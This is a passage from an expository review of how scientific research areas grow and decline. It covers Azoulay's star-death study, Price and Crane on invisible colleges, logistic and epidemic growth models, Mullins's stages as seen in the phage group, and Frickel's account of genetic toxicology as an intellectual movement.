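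They compiled a list of 12,935 eminent life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. For each paper that one of the 452 had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they gathered articles with similar titles, abstracts and keywords and called the set a subfield. They didn't use citations or co-authorship to draw these boundaries because they wanted to study those, among other things. This gave 3,076 subfields, with an average of about 76 articles each at the time of the death.

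They compared these subfields with 31,142 others around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. The matching papers had appeared in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and their senior authors were within five years of the dead star's age. Before the deaths, publication rose and fell in much the same way in both groups, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the death. The main results held both for sudden deaths and for deaths after long illnesses, when a star might have had time to groom a successor.

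After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison group would predict. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more, and after five years these outsiders' extra papers had fully offset the loss. NIH grants fell by about 23 per cent for collaborators and rose by about 12 per cent for others.

The extra papers were often important ones. Azoulay and colleagues sorted papers by non-collaborators according to how their citations compared with those of all articles published in the same year:

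| Citation rank of the papers | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3 per cent |
| Second quarter | +1 per cent |
| Third quarter | +3 per cent |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13 per cent |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26 per cent |
| Top 1 per cent | +38 per cent |

The changes in the bottom three rows of the ranking, up to the 75th percentile, are too small to distinguish from zero.

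Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central problems, but the increase was in papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier literature.

The outsiders' success can be consistent with the pivot penalty because the two studies answer different questions. Hill and colleagues compared the impact of papers at different distances from their authors' earlier work, while Azoulay and colleagues counted how many strong papers a subfield gained when an obstacle disappeared. The outsiders chose to enter, probably because they had a promising idea, and they may have been much better prepared than the average scientist who changes field. Most also moved between neighbouring parts of biomedical research. Each subfield was only a few dozen articles, so an outsider could work on the same corridor as people in it.

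Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. In subfields whose star had more citations than the median, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 per cent after the star's death. Where the star had fewer, the rise was about 4 per cent and may have been due to chance. Direct control over money or journals was apparently not the obstacle, since only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH review panels in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals.

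Collaborators could also maintain the barrier after the star was gone. Outsiders tended to enter less when the star's co-authors sat on grant panels or received much of the subfield's funding, and when the subfield's researchers mostly worked with one another. Many of these differences were not statistically reliable, and such subfields may differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, an area too new to have a dominant figure should be easier to enter than an established one, but Azoulay and colleagues studied only areas that already had a star.

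## Informal networks and the growth curve of a research area

Co-authors may have kept outsiders away from the subfield of a star scientist who died, but they can also bring people in. Researchers often hear about a promising problem from somebody already working on it, who may then lend them materials or read their first draft. In the 1960s sociologists began to ask whether such contacts could explain how research areas grow, and whether counts of papers and authors followed a recognisable curve as an area grew.

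### Price's invisible colleges

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, thought science had grown too large for anyone to keep up with by reading. In his book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he argued that the leading researchers in each area solved this problem by forming small informal groups. He called them invisible colleges, a name the chemist Robert Boyle had used for his own circle in the 1640s.

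Harvey quotes Price's description of how these groups worked. Members sent one another drafts long before publication and arranged short working visits to one another's institutions. Over a few years, everyone important in the area had worked with everyone else, and they felt more loyalty to the group than to the universities that paid them. Price put the upper limit at about 100 members because he thought personal relationships could not hold a larger group together.

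In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) also looked for these groups in reference lists. He reported that scientists cite the whole stock of older papers more or less at random, at an average of one citation per paper per year. They also strongly prefer very recent papers, and this preference halves with every two or three years of a paper's age. The recent papers form clumps, citing papers in their own clump often and papers in other clumps much less. A typical clump was the work of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two, and Price thought it often corresponded to an invisible college.

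Price found that about half of the papers in a research area come from roughly the square root of the number of authors, so in an area with 400 authors, about 20 would write half. Most authors who have published only one or two papers never publish again. Price suggested that a scientific population growing by 7 per cent a year might be gaining 17 per cent and losing 10.

Reference lists can't show whether authors know one another, because people also cite strangers, so someone had to ask the authors.

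### Crane's questionnaires

Price encouraged sociologists who wanted to know whether scientists formed social groups or simply read one another's papers. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) recalls that Price invited several researchers, including her and Nicholas Mullins, to a small conference in his office.

Diana Crane studied two research areas for her book *Invisible Colleges* (1972). She surveyed 102 authors in mathematics who worked on the theory of finite groups and 221 in rural sociology who studied how farmers take up new seeds and methods. She combined their publication records with questionnaires about their ties to other scientists, such as collaborators and thesis supervisors.

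In an earlier paper on the rural sociologists, Crane proposed two signs that a research area is socially organised. Its authors should have more ties with one another than with outsiders, and some should be much more involved than others. The first sign was absent, because the rural sociologists named people who had never published in the area about as often as people who had. *Diana Crane – Testing the 'Invisible College' Hypothesis* (2011), a blog post that summarises the paper, puts the ratio of insiders to outsiders at 49 to 51. But the choices of outsiders were spread over many people, and only one outsider was named more than ten times. The rural sociologists therefore had many outside influences, but no group of outsiders influenced them as much as their own leaders did.

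The second sign was clear. Crane sorted the authors by how much they had published in the area and whether they were still working in it:

| Group | Papers in the area | Still working in it | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| High producers | More than 10 | Yes | 8 |
| Medium producers | 4 to 10 | Yes | 11 |
| Aspirants | Fewer than 4 | Yes | 33 |
| Defectors | 4 to 10 | No | 9 |
| Transients | Fewer than 4 | No | 86 |

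Of these 147 people, 95 had left, and every author with more than ten papers had stayed. This fits Price's picture of a small core and a large population that passes through.

Crane then traced indirect ties using a method devised by the sociologist James Coleman. Suppose Ann names Ben, and Ben names Carla. Carla's ideas can reach Ann through Ben, even if Ann has no contact with Carla. Coleman recorded the choices in a square table, with a row for each person choosing and a column for each person chosen. Multiplying the table by itself gives the two-step links, and multiplying the result by the original table gives the three-step links. Crane found that a tie to even one highly productive scientist brought less productive people into a large network of communication and influence. Many of the others had also written theses under the high producers or papers with them.

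Crane used "invisible college" for the network of productive scientists who link separate groups of collaborators within an area. The wider area resembled what the sociologist Charles Kadushin called a social circle, which has no clear boundary or formal leader and whose members can influence others they have never met. She distinguished both from a school, whose members accept one leader's ideas uncritically and ignore outside criticism.

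The questionnaires are better evidence of contact than reference lists, but some of the choices may reflect fame rather than influence, because someone who has written twenty papers is more likely to come to mind than someone who has written two. In 1989 Crane herself called the general model she had built on these studies highly speculative. The model described change over time, but she had surveyed each area only once.

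### Early ideas and later authors

In *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, Crane and a French colleague (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969) examined the variables used in 25 years of publications from one research area in sociology. About a third of the innovations appeared when only 5 per cent of the eventual authors had published. If the area had 221 authors, like Crane's rural sociologists, 5 per cent would be about eleven people.

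The earliest authors had an advantage, though, because almost any variable is new when hardly anyone has published, whereas the two-hundredth author has to find something the others missed. The figure therefore doesn't show that the earliest authors were more inventive.

The most widely used innovations seem to have spread through personal influence, from highly visible scientists in the area to a growing network of adopters. Crane suggested that this process could explain the growth curve Price had found in science as a whole.

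### The logistic curve

Price noted that the literature and workforce of science had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time. His explanation was that if each paper is cited once a year and each new paper cites about twelve others, the literature grows by about a twelfth, or 8 per cent, a year. The calculation puts no limit on growth, but money and people eventually run out, so growth slows. According to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Price considered the resulting S-shaped, or logistic, curve more important than the rapid growth.

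Applied to the people in a research area, the logistic model is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of people who have entered the area, and dN/dt is the number entering per year. The ceiling K is the number of people who could ever enter. The rate r is the number of recruits each member brings in per year when almost everyone who could enter has not yet done so.

Each of an area's N members recruits by talking to others among the K people who could ever join. A share N/K of those people have already joined, so only the remaining share, 1 − N/K, can be recruited. At first this share is close to 1, and the area grows almost exponentially. Growth is fastest when N is half of K. After that, members increasingly meet people who are already in the area, and growth slows until it stops at K.

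The model assumes that every member recruits equally well, but Crane found that a few high producers supervised and influenced many of the others. The equation can still describe the average, but if two or three leading members left a young area, it might stop growing long before it reached K.

### Why an early curve hides the ceiling

The equation has an exact solution:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) e^(−rt))

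N₀ is the number of people at the start. Suppose that ten people begin to work on a problem and r is 0.5, so the area at first doubles about every 1.4 years. The table shows how many people it has with a ceiling of 1,000, with a ceiling of 10,000, and with no ceiling at all:

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 110 | 120 | 122 |
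| 10 | 600 | 1,290 | 1,480 |
| 15 | 950 | 6,440 | 18,100 |

One ceiling is ten times the other, but at year 5 the two counts differ by only about 10 per cent. Two careful people could easily disagree by that much about which authors belong to the area. The early curve is therefore weak evidence about the ceiling, which also limits what anyone can conclude from counts of AI safety papers.

In practice the problem is worse, because nobody knows r either. An area with no ceiling and a slightly lower r of 0.48 would have 42 people at year 3, 68 at year 4 and 110 at year 5, compared with 43, 69 and 110 for the area with a ceiling of 1,000. Even with perfect counts, it would be hard to tell the two areas apart at year 5, although by year 10 the one with no ceiling would be twice the size of the other.

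The sign to look for is a fall in growth per member, r(1 − N/K). When an area reaches a tenth of its ceiling, this rate has fallen by only a tenth, from 50 to 45 per cent a year in the example. Growing from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it takes (ln 9)/r years, or about 3.2 doubling times, whatever the size of the ceiling. In the example, this takes a little over four years.

Price used a similar rule of three doubling periods for science as a whole. He thought that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling short of the old trend since about 1950, so he expected a "virtual breakdown" 30 to 45 years later. He also expected developing countries to keep world science growing at its usual rate. The forecast depends on his judgment that the slowdown came from a ceiling and not from a temporary cause. He did not define "breakdown" precisely,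 so it is hard to tell whether he was right.

### Researchers as carriers of an idea

Epidemiologists have more detailed models of contagion. They divide a population into people who could catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered, and estimate how fast people move from each group to the next. *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005) applied such models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, drawings that physicists use to organise long calculations about particles.

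The team chose this case because one of its members, the historian David Kaiser, had used letters, preprints and interviews to reconstruct how Feynman diagrams passed from person to person in the United States and Britain. The team counted users by going through the main physics journals page by page. Citation searches would have been misleading, because many early authors cited the original papers without using the diagrams, and by the early 1950s many others used the diagrams without citing the papers. More than 80 per cent of the early users in each country were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers when they began.

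The model's estimate of how many physicists in the United States were ready to learn the diagrams at the start was very uncertain, averaging 96 across all the well-fitting solutions with a standard deviation of 77. For Japan, the best solution implied that each user would bring in about 50 others, while the average solution implied 17. None of the three countries' curves had begun to level off, so the data gave little information about a ceiling. The ceiling was also rising, because the number of American physics graduate students was doubling about every six years.

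Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, fitted a similar model to six fields. It has four groups: susceptible researchers (S), who might take up the idea; exposed ones (E), who are learning it but have not published; infected ones (I), who publish on it; and recovered ones (R), who have stopped. Their total is N, and four equations describe the flow between them:

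dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Λ is the rate at which new potential researchers, such as students, arrive. β measures how often contact with an active researcher starts somebody learning. On average, a person takes 1/κ years to go from learning the idea to publishing on it, and stays active for 1/γ years. ρ allows for further contacts that speed up learning, though it made almost no difference in most of the fields. The ratio β/γ, known as R₀, is the number of people an active researcher would bring in if everyone else were still susceptible.

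The fitted values, with the times converted to years, were:

| Field | Susceptible at the start | β | Years of learning (1/κ) | Years active (1/γ) | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 930 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | 14 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Prions and scrapie | 14,262 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 influenza | 9,057 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 30,464 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 |
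| Quantum computing | 11,627 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Some of these numbers make sense. The learning times are about as long as a doctorate or a postdoctoral post. Bettencourt and colleagues point out that β is highest in the two theoretical fields and lowest in the two most experimental ones, perhaps because learning a pencil-and-paper technique is easier than setting up a laboratory.

Other fitted values are implausible as descriptions of people. A theorist working on cosmic strings would stay active for only seven months, less time than many papers take to appear. Each researcher on inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, would recruit 64 others. Bettencourt and colleagues explain that the inflation fit hardly depends on the contact rate, so that figure means very little.

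They also used the model to predict that work on carbon nanotubes might level off within a decade or so, and that work on quantum computing would begin to level off in five to ten years. Governments and companies have since put far more money into quantum computing. A model fitted to earlier counts cannot predict this kind of funding increase, which raises the size a field can reach before it levels off.

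### Does the curve show contagion?

Warren Hagstrom objected in a review of Crane's book that linear or exponential curves fit most of her graphs just as well as logistic ones (quoted in Chubin 1985, *Beyond Invisible Colleges*). Different curves suggest different causes. Linear growth, for example, could come from a steady intake of ten new doctoral students a year, without any contagion. Crane also argued that areas with few personal ties grow linearly, which cannot be tested if the curves are indistinguishable.

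The six fields support Hagstrom's objection. Research on inflation grew in an almost straight line for more than twenty years, yet it has the highest contact rate in the table. In the epidemic model, a straight line can mean that ideas spread so quickly that only the supply of new researchers limits growth. A straight line is therefore consistent with both very weak and very strong ties.

The epidemic models also fit well partly because they are flexible. The model for the six fields has nine adjustable numbers, four for the starting groups and five for the rates. For quantum computing, Bettencourt and colleagues also let the supply of susceptible researchers grow only from 1990, and they acknowledge that other models might do as well. In the Feynman study, they tried models with and without a learning period and with and without sceptics. For the Soviet Union, the average error per data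 point was 1.49 authors for the simplest model and 1.44 for the other two, so the Soviet counts can hardly show which of the three mechanisms was at work.

Daryl Chubin, an American sociologist of science, worried that a specialty has no natural edge, so the shape of its growth curve depends on which papers the analyst includes. The analyst will find a few persistent authors and many who appear once, and if the persistent ones automatically count as an invisible college, one will turn up in every field. Chubin warned that a specialty might be only a reification, an abstraction that analysts mistake for a real thing. Harvey makes a related complaint that the theory is circular, because analysts assume that rapid growth needs an invisible college and then infer one from rapid growth.

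Crane's questionnaires partly answer Chubin, because Crane's test could have failed, and on the simple count of insiders and outsiders it did. Other searches for invisible colleges have failed completely. *Invisible colleges as science elites* reports an intensive study of the committees that advised the American government on science. The study found no sign of an elite in how members were chosen or how long they served, and concluded that the committees could not be part of the circuits Price had described. Committees are not research areas, but the result shows that a search for an invisible college can fail.

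Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, followed co-authorship in eight fields from their beginnings to maturity. They found that as a field develops, small groups with no authors in common give way to a much larger connected network. Defining a field does not guarantee that its authors will link up in this way.

The best reply comes from the spread of Feynman diagrams, where historians know who taught whom from sources other than the growth curve. Those sources also show people blocking the spread. At the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Robert Oppenheimer kept Freeman Dyson, the diagrams' main advocate, from winning people over for several weeks, until Hans Bethe intervened. In Moscow, Lev Landau allowed no discussion of the diagrams in his famous seminar. Personal contact clearly mattered here, but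 learning the diagrams took practice, and an idea that people can learn from a paper may spread with less contact.

Hagstrom's objection therefore weakens growth curves as evidence but leaves the evidence for networks largely intact. Looking back in 1989, Crane thought later studies had mostly supported her ideas.

### How an area declines

In the logistic model, N rises to K and stays there, so the model does not describe decline. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), a review, likewise recommends epidemic models mainly for the expansion stage.

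Epidemic models can describe a fall in the number of active researchers. In the simplest version, without a learning stage, the number falls once the susceptible share of the population, S/N, drops below γ/β, because active researchers then leave faster than they recruit replacements. With an R₀ of 2.5, this happens when fewer than 40 per cent are still susceptible.

Research areas can also shrink while there are still plenty of people to recruit. New authors began entering cosmic string research more slowly, which Bettencourt and colleagues attribute to astronomical measurements that favoured the rival theory of inflation. Research on prions, the misshapen proteins that cause mad cow disease, showed signs of slowing after funding fell short in the late 1990s.

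The rural sociologists whom Crane surveyed are a clearer case. Their work on how innovations spread, known as diffusion research, began with a 1943 study of Iowa farmers who took up hybrid seed corn. *The Origins and Development of the Diffusion of Innovations Paradigm as an Example of Scientific Growth* (Thomas Valente and Everett Rogers, 1995) describes how rural sociologists later dropped the subject. Support for the work fell, and the main questions seemed to have been answered. Rogers had been a leading researcher in the area, so he knew it at first hand, but his reputation was closely tied to it.

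The two reasons are hard to separate. An agency that believes a question is settled will stop funding studies of it, and researchers who lose their funding may decide that the question was settled anyway. Crane's data suggest that the problems themselves were part of the cause. In the last ten years of the period she studied, authors introduced fewer innovations and adopted fewer of other people's. A shortage of money would reduce the number of papers, but it is less obvious why it would make the remaining researchers less open to new ideas.

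Bettencourt and colleagues found that the number of new papers each year is roughly proportional to the number of new authors raised to a power, α. With an α of 1.32, as in nanotube research, twice as many new authors produce about 2.5 times as many papers. With 0.78, as in prion research, they produce only 1.7 times as many. The team interprets a value below 1 as a typical sign of closing opportunities, so α might give early warning of a field's decline. But research on H5N1 influenza, or bird flu, had an α of 0.87 while it was growing fast and showed no sign of levelling off, so a low value may only mean that a subject needs large teams.

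Counts of authors can also hide a decline, because the curves in these studies add up everyone who has ever published, and that total can flatten but never fall. In the logistic equation, the curve levels off either when N approaches K, because everyone who might join has joined, or when r falls toward zero, because members have stopped recruiting. The second explanation fits the rural sociologists better, since new sociologists kept finishing their training but fewer of them chose diffusion research.

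## How a small group becomes a specialty

A growth curve shows how many people enter a research area, but not whether they share a laboratory, train students together or have only read the same papers. Nicholas Mullins studied these relationships directly and used them to explain how a few people working on the same problem can become a specialty.

### Mullins's four stages

In *The development of a scientific specialty*, Mullins (1972) based his model of how specialties form on the phage group, a set of physicists and biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. A year later he applied it to American sociology. He looked at four kinds of tie between scientists: discussing current research, writing papers together, working in the same laboratory, and teaching or learning from each other. In Harvey's account of the model, a group passes through four stages as these ties multiply and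 become more stable.

Mullins called the starting point the normal stage. Two or more established scientists begin to see a problem in the same new way, perhaps without knowing one another. They have no students in common, and each usually has other projects. The name is confusing because Kuhn used "normal science" for the work of a settled community, which these scientists have not yet formed. To go further, some of them have to gather around a particular finding or idea and start talking to one another. Most don't, and nobody notices, because each of them finishes the project and takes up another.

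In the network stage, pairs and trios of scientists regularly exchange results and recruit one another. They seldom think of themselves as a group, and their partnerships dissolve easily. Mullins thought a network needs a research success at this point to develop further. Successful networks also tend to agree on a programme statement, which sets out the problems they will work on and their methods. Without either, members drift back to their other commitments.

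A cluster forms when members become aware of themselves as a group, and they or outsiders often give the group a name. It usually has three or more researchers with doctorates and some graduate students, at one or a few institutions. Members write many papers together and talk mostly to one another, but people come and go quickly and the cluster depends on personal ties. It can disappear if the leader leaves or the money runs out before universities have created posts for its graduates.

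At the specialty stage, training and hiring no longer depend on those personal ties. The cluster's success breaks it up, because one institution cannot employ all its good students. They take posts elsewhere and train their own students. Members now know much of one another's work only from journals, and they lose the cluster's sense of community. A specialty can still die if it stops attracting recruits.

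Mullins also listed what a group needs to get through these stages: one or more people to supply the ideas and organise the work, a place where students can train and researchers can work closely together, money, good problems and some luck. He gave most weight to the programme, because he thought that scientists who move from one empirical problem to the next without a guiding theory are unlikely to form a coherent group. He did not explain why some groups get money and laboratories and others don't. Harvey considers this a serious gap, since those resources come from outside the group.

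### The phage group

Max Delbrück trained as a physicist under Niels Bohr. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*, he became interested in heredity after a lecture in which Bohr suggested that physics and biology might offer complementary accounts of life. In 1937 he visited Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory, where geneticists bred fruit flies. Delbrück wanted to study how living things copy themselves, and he thought even a fly was too complicated. He chose bacteriophages, or phages, instead because these viruses are simple and multiply very quickly.

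Other scientists, including biochemists, geneticists and crystallographers, were studying large biological molecules at the time. Mullins places them all in the normal stage because they worked on related problems with little contact. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, dates Delbrück's phage research from 1938 and his collaboration with Salvador Luria from 1942. The two were at different universities, and the Second World War cut off many others who might have joined them. Mullins found little systematic communication among phage researchers until 1946.

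Delbrück realised in the early 1940s that ordinary university teaching would not bring him enough students in time to build on his and Luria's first discoveries. He decided to teach phage methods in a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. From 1946 he, Luria and Alfred Hershey used the course to recruit systematically. Physicists could try phage research there without first giving up their jobs, which made changing fields less risky. Schrödinger's *What is Life?* (1944) also drew physicists to the problem of heredity. More than 40 per cent of the phage group came from physics.

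By 1948 Delbrück was at the California Institute of Technology, where he could train his own graduate students. Cold Spring Harbor offered seminars and funded short visits and postdoctoral work. The researchers developed shared rules for choosing and presenting experiments, and other biologists began to recognise them as a group. These changes made them a cluster by Mullins's criteria.

However, the group had no stable core. Mullins found that most members stayed only briefly, including most of the earliest ones. Crane found the opposite among the rural sociologists, whose most productive authors all stayed. A group can apparently keep going despite turnover if it recruits fast enough and the newcomers adopt its standards.

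The phage researchers soon had major results. In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase tracked which parts of a phage enter a bacterium, and their experiment supported earlier evidence that genes consist of DNA. The next year James Watson, a former student of Luria's, and Francis Crick, who had come from physics, proposed the double helix structure of DNA. They relied partly on X-ray data from Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin in London.

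Phage research then became part of molecular biology, which explains living processes by the structure and behaviour of large molecules. Its researchers soon spread out again. Sydney Brenner wrote in 1963 that nearly all the field's classical problems had been solved or would be within ten years. He moved on to the nervous system of a small worm, and others began studying embryos, cancer or behaviour.

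Molecular biology fits Mullins's last stage awkwardly. Olby wrote that it had no societies or international congresses of its own, and that most university departments with that name were attempts to combine existing departments. He slightly overstated the case, because European biologists founded the European Molecular Biology Organization in 1964. But even the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, which began in 1959, was the idea of a publisher, Kurt Jacoby, who had to persuade the scientists to support it.

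Biochemists also claimed the subject, and one described molecular biologists as "biochemists practising without a licence". In 1968 a British working group under John Kendrew recommended more money for molecular biology. The Biochemical Society replied that the subject was very much a part of biochemistry. Molecular biologists did not have the separate institutions that usually mark a discipline, but they advised governments and influenced research spending, which Olby thinks made them at least an influential network.

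### Reading the stages backwards

In 1972, Belver Griffith and Mullins compared several close-knit scientific groups and found that each had acknowledged intellectual and organisational leaders, a geographical centre and a fairly short period of intense activity. They concluded that such small groups can cause major changes in a discipline.

Comparing only successful groups cannot show why they succeeded. Suppose 100 small groups form, ten become specialties, and all ten had a strong leader. Someone who studied only those ten would think leadership was decisive. But if 60 of the 90 groups that failed also had a strong leader, only 14 per cent of the groups with one succeeded, compared with 10 per cent of all groups.

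Nicolas Rashevsky's mathematical biology shows that a group can have a programme, funding and its own journal and still fail. Neither biologists nor physicists accepted the work, so his students had no obvious employers outside his group, and what Mullins would call his cluster had nowhere to disperse.

Harvey also objects to how Mullins chose his groups. The phage group got its name and list of members only in retrospect, after people knew how important it was. Mullins also used loose rules for membership, grouping scientists who cited similar sources, had worked or studied together, or did work that they or others considered similar. With rules this flexible, an analyst can usually find a set of people who fit the four stages.

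Mullins applied his model to sociology at the University of Chicago, but Harvey, who had studied the Chicago sociologists closely, concluded that the account was too inaccurate to support it. Mullins put Herbert Blumer at the centre of a group that included Everett Hughes and Howard Becker. Harvey replies that Hughes was not a follower of Blumer and that Becker was Hughes's student. Mullins also blamed the department's decline partly on the death of the philosopher George Herbert Mead, but did not mention the Depression or the retirement in 1934 of Robert Park, a leading figure in the department. Mullins had conceded that the early Chicago group needed more study to see whether it fitted the model.

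Harvey also thinks that Mullins underrated deliberate planning. Mullins held that individual personalities aren't needed to explain how groups move from stage to stage. According to Harvey, Delbrück and other physicists decided in 1933 or 1934 to take over part of biology, years before the phage group existed. It is hard to know how definite that plan was, since Delbrück had not yet chosen phages. But he certainly planned the summer course to solve a shortage of students, and the group probably would not have grown as it did without him.

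Later evidence supports part of the sequence. Bettencourt and colleagues saw small groups of co-authors, much like Mullins's pairs and trios, join into one large network. But all eight fields they studied matured, so the finding does not show whether failed groups followed the same path for a while.

### Specialties that form around tools

Mullins expected a successful group to have a new theory to promote, but some specialties grow around a technique. The British sociologist John Law made this argument in the 1970s about protein crystallographers, who pass X-rays through proteins and work out the arrangement of the atoms from the resulting patterns. In the 1930s, as Olby recounts, William Astbury at Leeds used the method on keratin, the protein in wool and horn. His laboratory later took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids. Crystallographers needed special equipment and long training,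 which gave them reasons to work together and read one another's papers without first agreeing on a new theory of life.

David Edge and Michael Mulkay described another route in their 1976 history of British radio astronomy. After 1945, physicists who had worked on wartime radar used similar equipment to study radio signals from space, with large groups at Cambridge and Manchester. They could stay in physics departments while they learned some astronomy, and they became accepted as astronomers without trying to overthrow what astronomers already believed. Optical astronomers had little reason to oppose them, because the radio groups weren't competing for the same telescopes or posts.

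The phage researchers' rapid recruitment and shared outlook may therefore be typical of groups that promote a new approach. A group with a useful instrument can grow more quietly, and it may not need a programme statement because the instrument largely determines the work.

### Movements inside science

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compare researchers who promote new ideas against opposition to people who join political movements. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme despite resistance from colleagues. Such a movement is political, even if it has nothing to do with government, because its members want to change who gets attention, money and posts. The radio astronomers would hardly count, because they met little resistance.

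Frickel and Gross make four claims about when movements arise and succeed. The most distinctive is that a movement is more likely to arise when high-status people in a field have complaints about its main direction. Breaking with the mainstream can damage a career, so Frickel and Gross think people do it only when they have a real grievance. Senior scholars can most easily take the risk because they have secure posts and resources. According to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, Frickel and Gross put well-connected younger scholars in a similar but less protected position. One of their examples is the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose disagreement with Talcott Parsons led to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations. Garfinkel had trained under Parsons at Harvard, so his connections may have mattered as much as his rank.

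They also argue that movements do better with access to resources such as jobs, research money, places to publish and prestige. Members eventually need secure academic posts if the movement is to last, and they compete for attention because academics can follow only a limited number of positions at once. A tight job market can help a movement at first by making people discontented.

Frickel and Gross also claim that movements grow faster when members can meet potential recruits regularly, for instance in laboratories, at conferences and in departments with graduate students. Delbrück's summer course did this for the phage group. Finally, they argue that members have to present their ideas in ways that appeal to potential recruits. Researchers are more likely to join if the new work fits their idea of what kind of scholar they are. Members also tell a history of the movement and explain how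 it differs from its rivals.

Some of these claims are hard to disprove. Money and jobs help almost any project, and once a movement has succeeded, it is easy to decide that its message must have appealed to people. The Understanding Society blog post *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) suggests that Frickel and Gross offer generalisations about favourable conditions more than a general theory, and finds little in their article on how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes. But Frickel and Gross looked at failed movements as well as successful ones, so their evidence is better suited to the question than Mullins's.

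In an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), Frickel said that scholars had mostly added to the theory and had not challenged its basic argument. He thought that more case studies would reveal little about general patterns, and he wanted comparisons between disciplines, countries and types of institution. He also wondered whether movements come in waves, since several interdisciplinary social sciences appeared in the 1930s and universities created degrees in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. He had not yet found a way to identify movements systematically over long periods.

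### Genetic toxicology

Frickel (2004) argues in *Chemical Consequences* that activist scientists created genetic toxicology, the study of whether chemicals and other agents damage genes. Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson discovered in 1941 that mustard gas causes mutations. For more than twenty years afterwards, geneticists mainly used such chemicals, called mutagens, as tools for studying genes. They tended to exchange results with others who worked on the same organism, such as fruit flies or bacteria, and seldom compared the effects of chemicals across laboratories. In Mullins's terms, they stayed in the normal stage despite having plenty of findings.

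In the late 1960s some geneticists began to worry that food additives, pesticides and other everyday chemicals might be causing mutations that people would pass to their children. Their most effective organiser was Alexander Hollaender, a biochemist who had been the first director of the biology division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In 1967, just after leaving that post, he toured European laboratories to interest scientists in the problem. Oak Ridge biologists held an informal discussion in April 1968, and about forty people came to a larger meeting that September, where they decided to create a professional society. The Environmental Mutagen Society began in 1969.

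Frickel counted conferences, training workshops, new societies and similar events to trace how quickly the field took shape. He also counted entries in the index of the journal *Mutation Research*:

| Measure | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the society | 87 (June 1969) | 452 (one year later) |
| Conferences, workshops and similar events per year | Fewer than 2 (1964–68) | About 13 (after 1969, to 1976) |
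| Index entries on chemical mutagens, per volume | 17.5 (1968) | 120 (1972) |
| Index entries on radiation, per volume | 22.5 (1968) | 28 (1972) |

In the same journal, entries on radiation rose by 24 per cent while entries on chemicals rose by 588 per cent, so the growth in chemical entries was not just part of a general expansion of mutation research. The society cannot be the whole cause, though, because Frickel dates the rise in publications from 1968, the year before the society was founded. The meetings probably led to more papers, and the papers to more meetings.

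In December 1969 the society had 276 members, including 119 from academic institutions, 57 from federal or foreign government laboratories, and 44 from industrial ones. They came from 31 kinds of department. Frickel explains that the founders deliberately recruited industrial scientists, whose companies wanted an early say in any regulation. Geneticists could see the work as an extension of their research, and public health officials could see it as a way to protect people. This is the kind of appeal Frickel and Gross have in mind.

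Members also did political work that looked like ordinary science. They tested preservatives for genetic effects, wrote in *Science* to call for bans and testified to Congress. In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which companies might have to test whether new chemicals cause mutations. The act created a lasting demand for genetic toxicologists. Mullins's model doesn't account for such an event, because he explained the growth of groups by what happens inside them.

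Scientists who were involved tend to describe the field's origins as a steady development. *Reflections on the Origins and Evolution of Genetic Toxicology*, for example, calls it a metamorphosis of mutation research. Frickel objects that nearly thirty years of findings had produced no such field before the activists began to organise. His case against a purely natural development is convincing, but it doesn't show that the activists alone were enough to create the field. They organised just as American environmentalism was becoming a mass movement, so their influence is hard to separate from that of public concern about pollution.

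Frickel calls genetic toxicology an interdiscipline, a field whose members deliberately keep its boundaries open to solve a problem that several disciplines share. Interdisciplines usually lack the control over doctoral training and hiring that disciplines have through university departments. Genetic toxicology was based mainly in government laboratories, so it was vulnerable to changes in agency priorities. In an interview published by the NIH, a scientist recalled that its environmental health institute had a genetic toxicology branch in the early 1980s, which no longer existed by the time of the interview. He thought interest had declined partly because the field's tests had become a normal part of toxicology. The movement had achieved much of what it wanted, so there was less need for a separate group to promote it.

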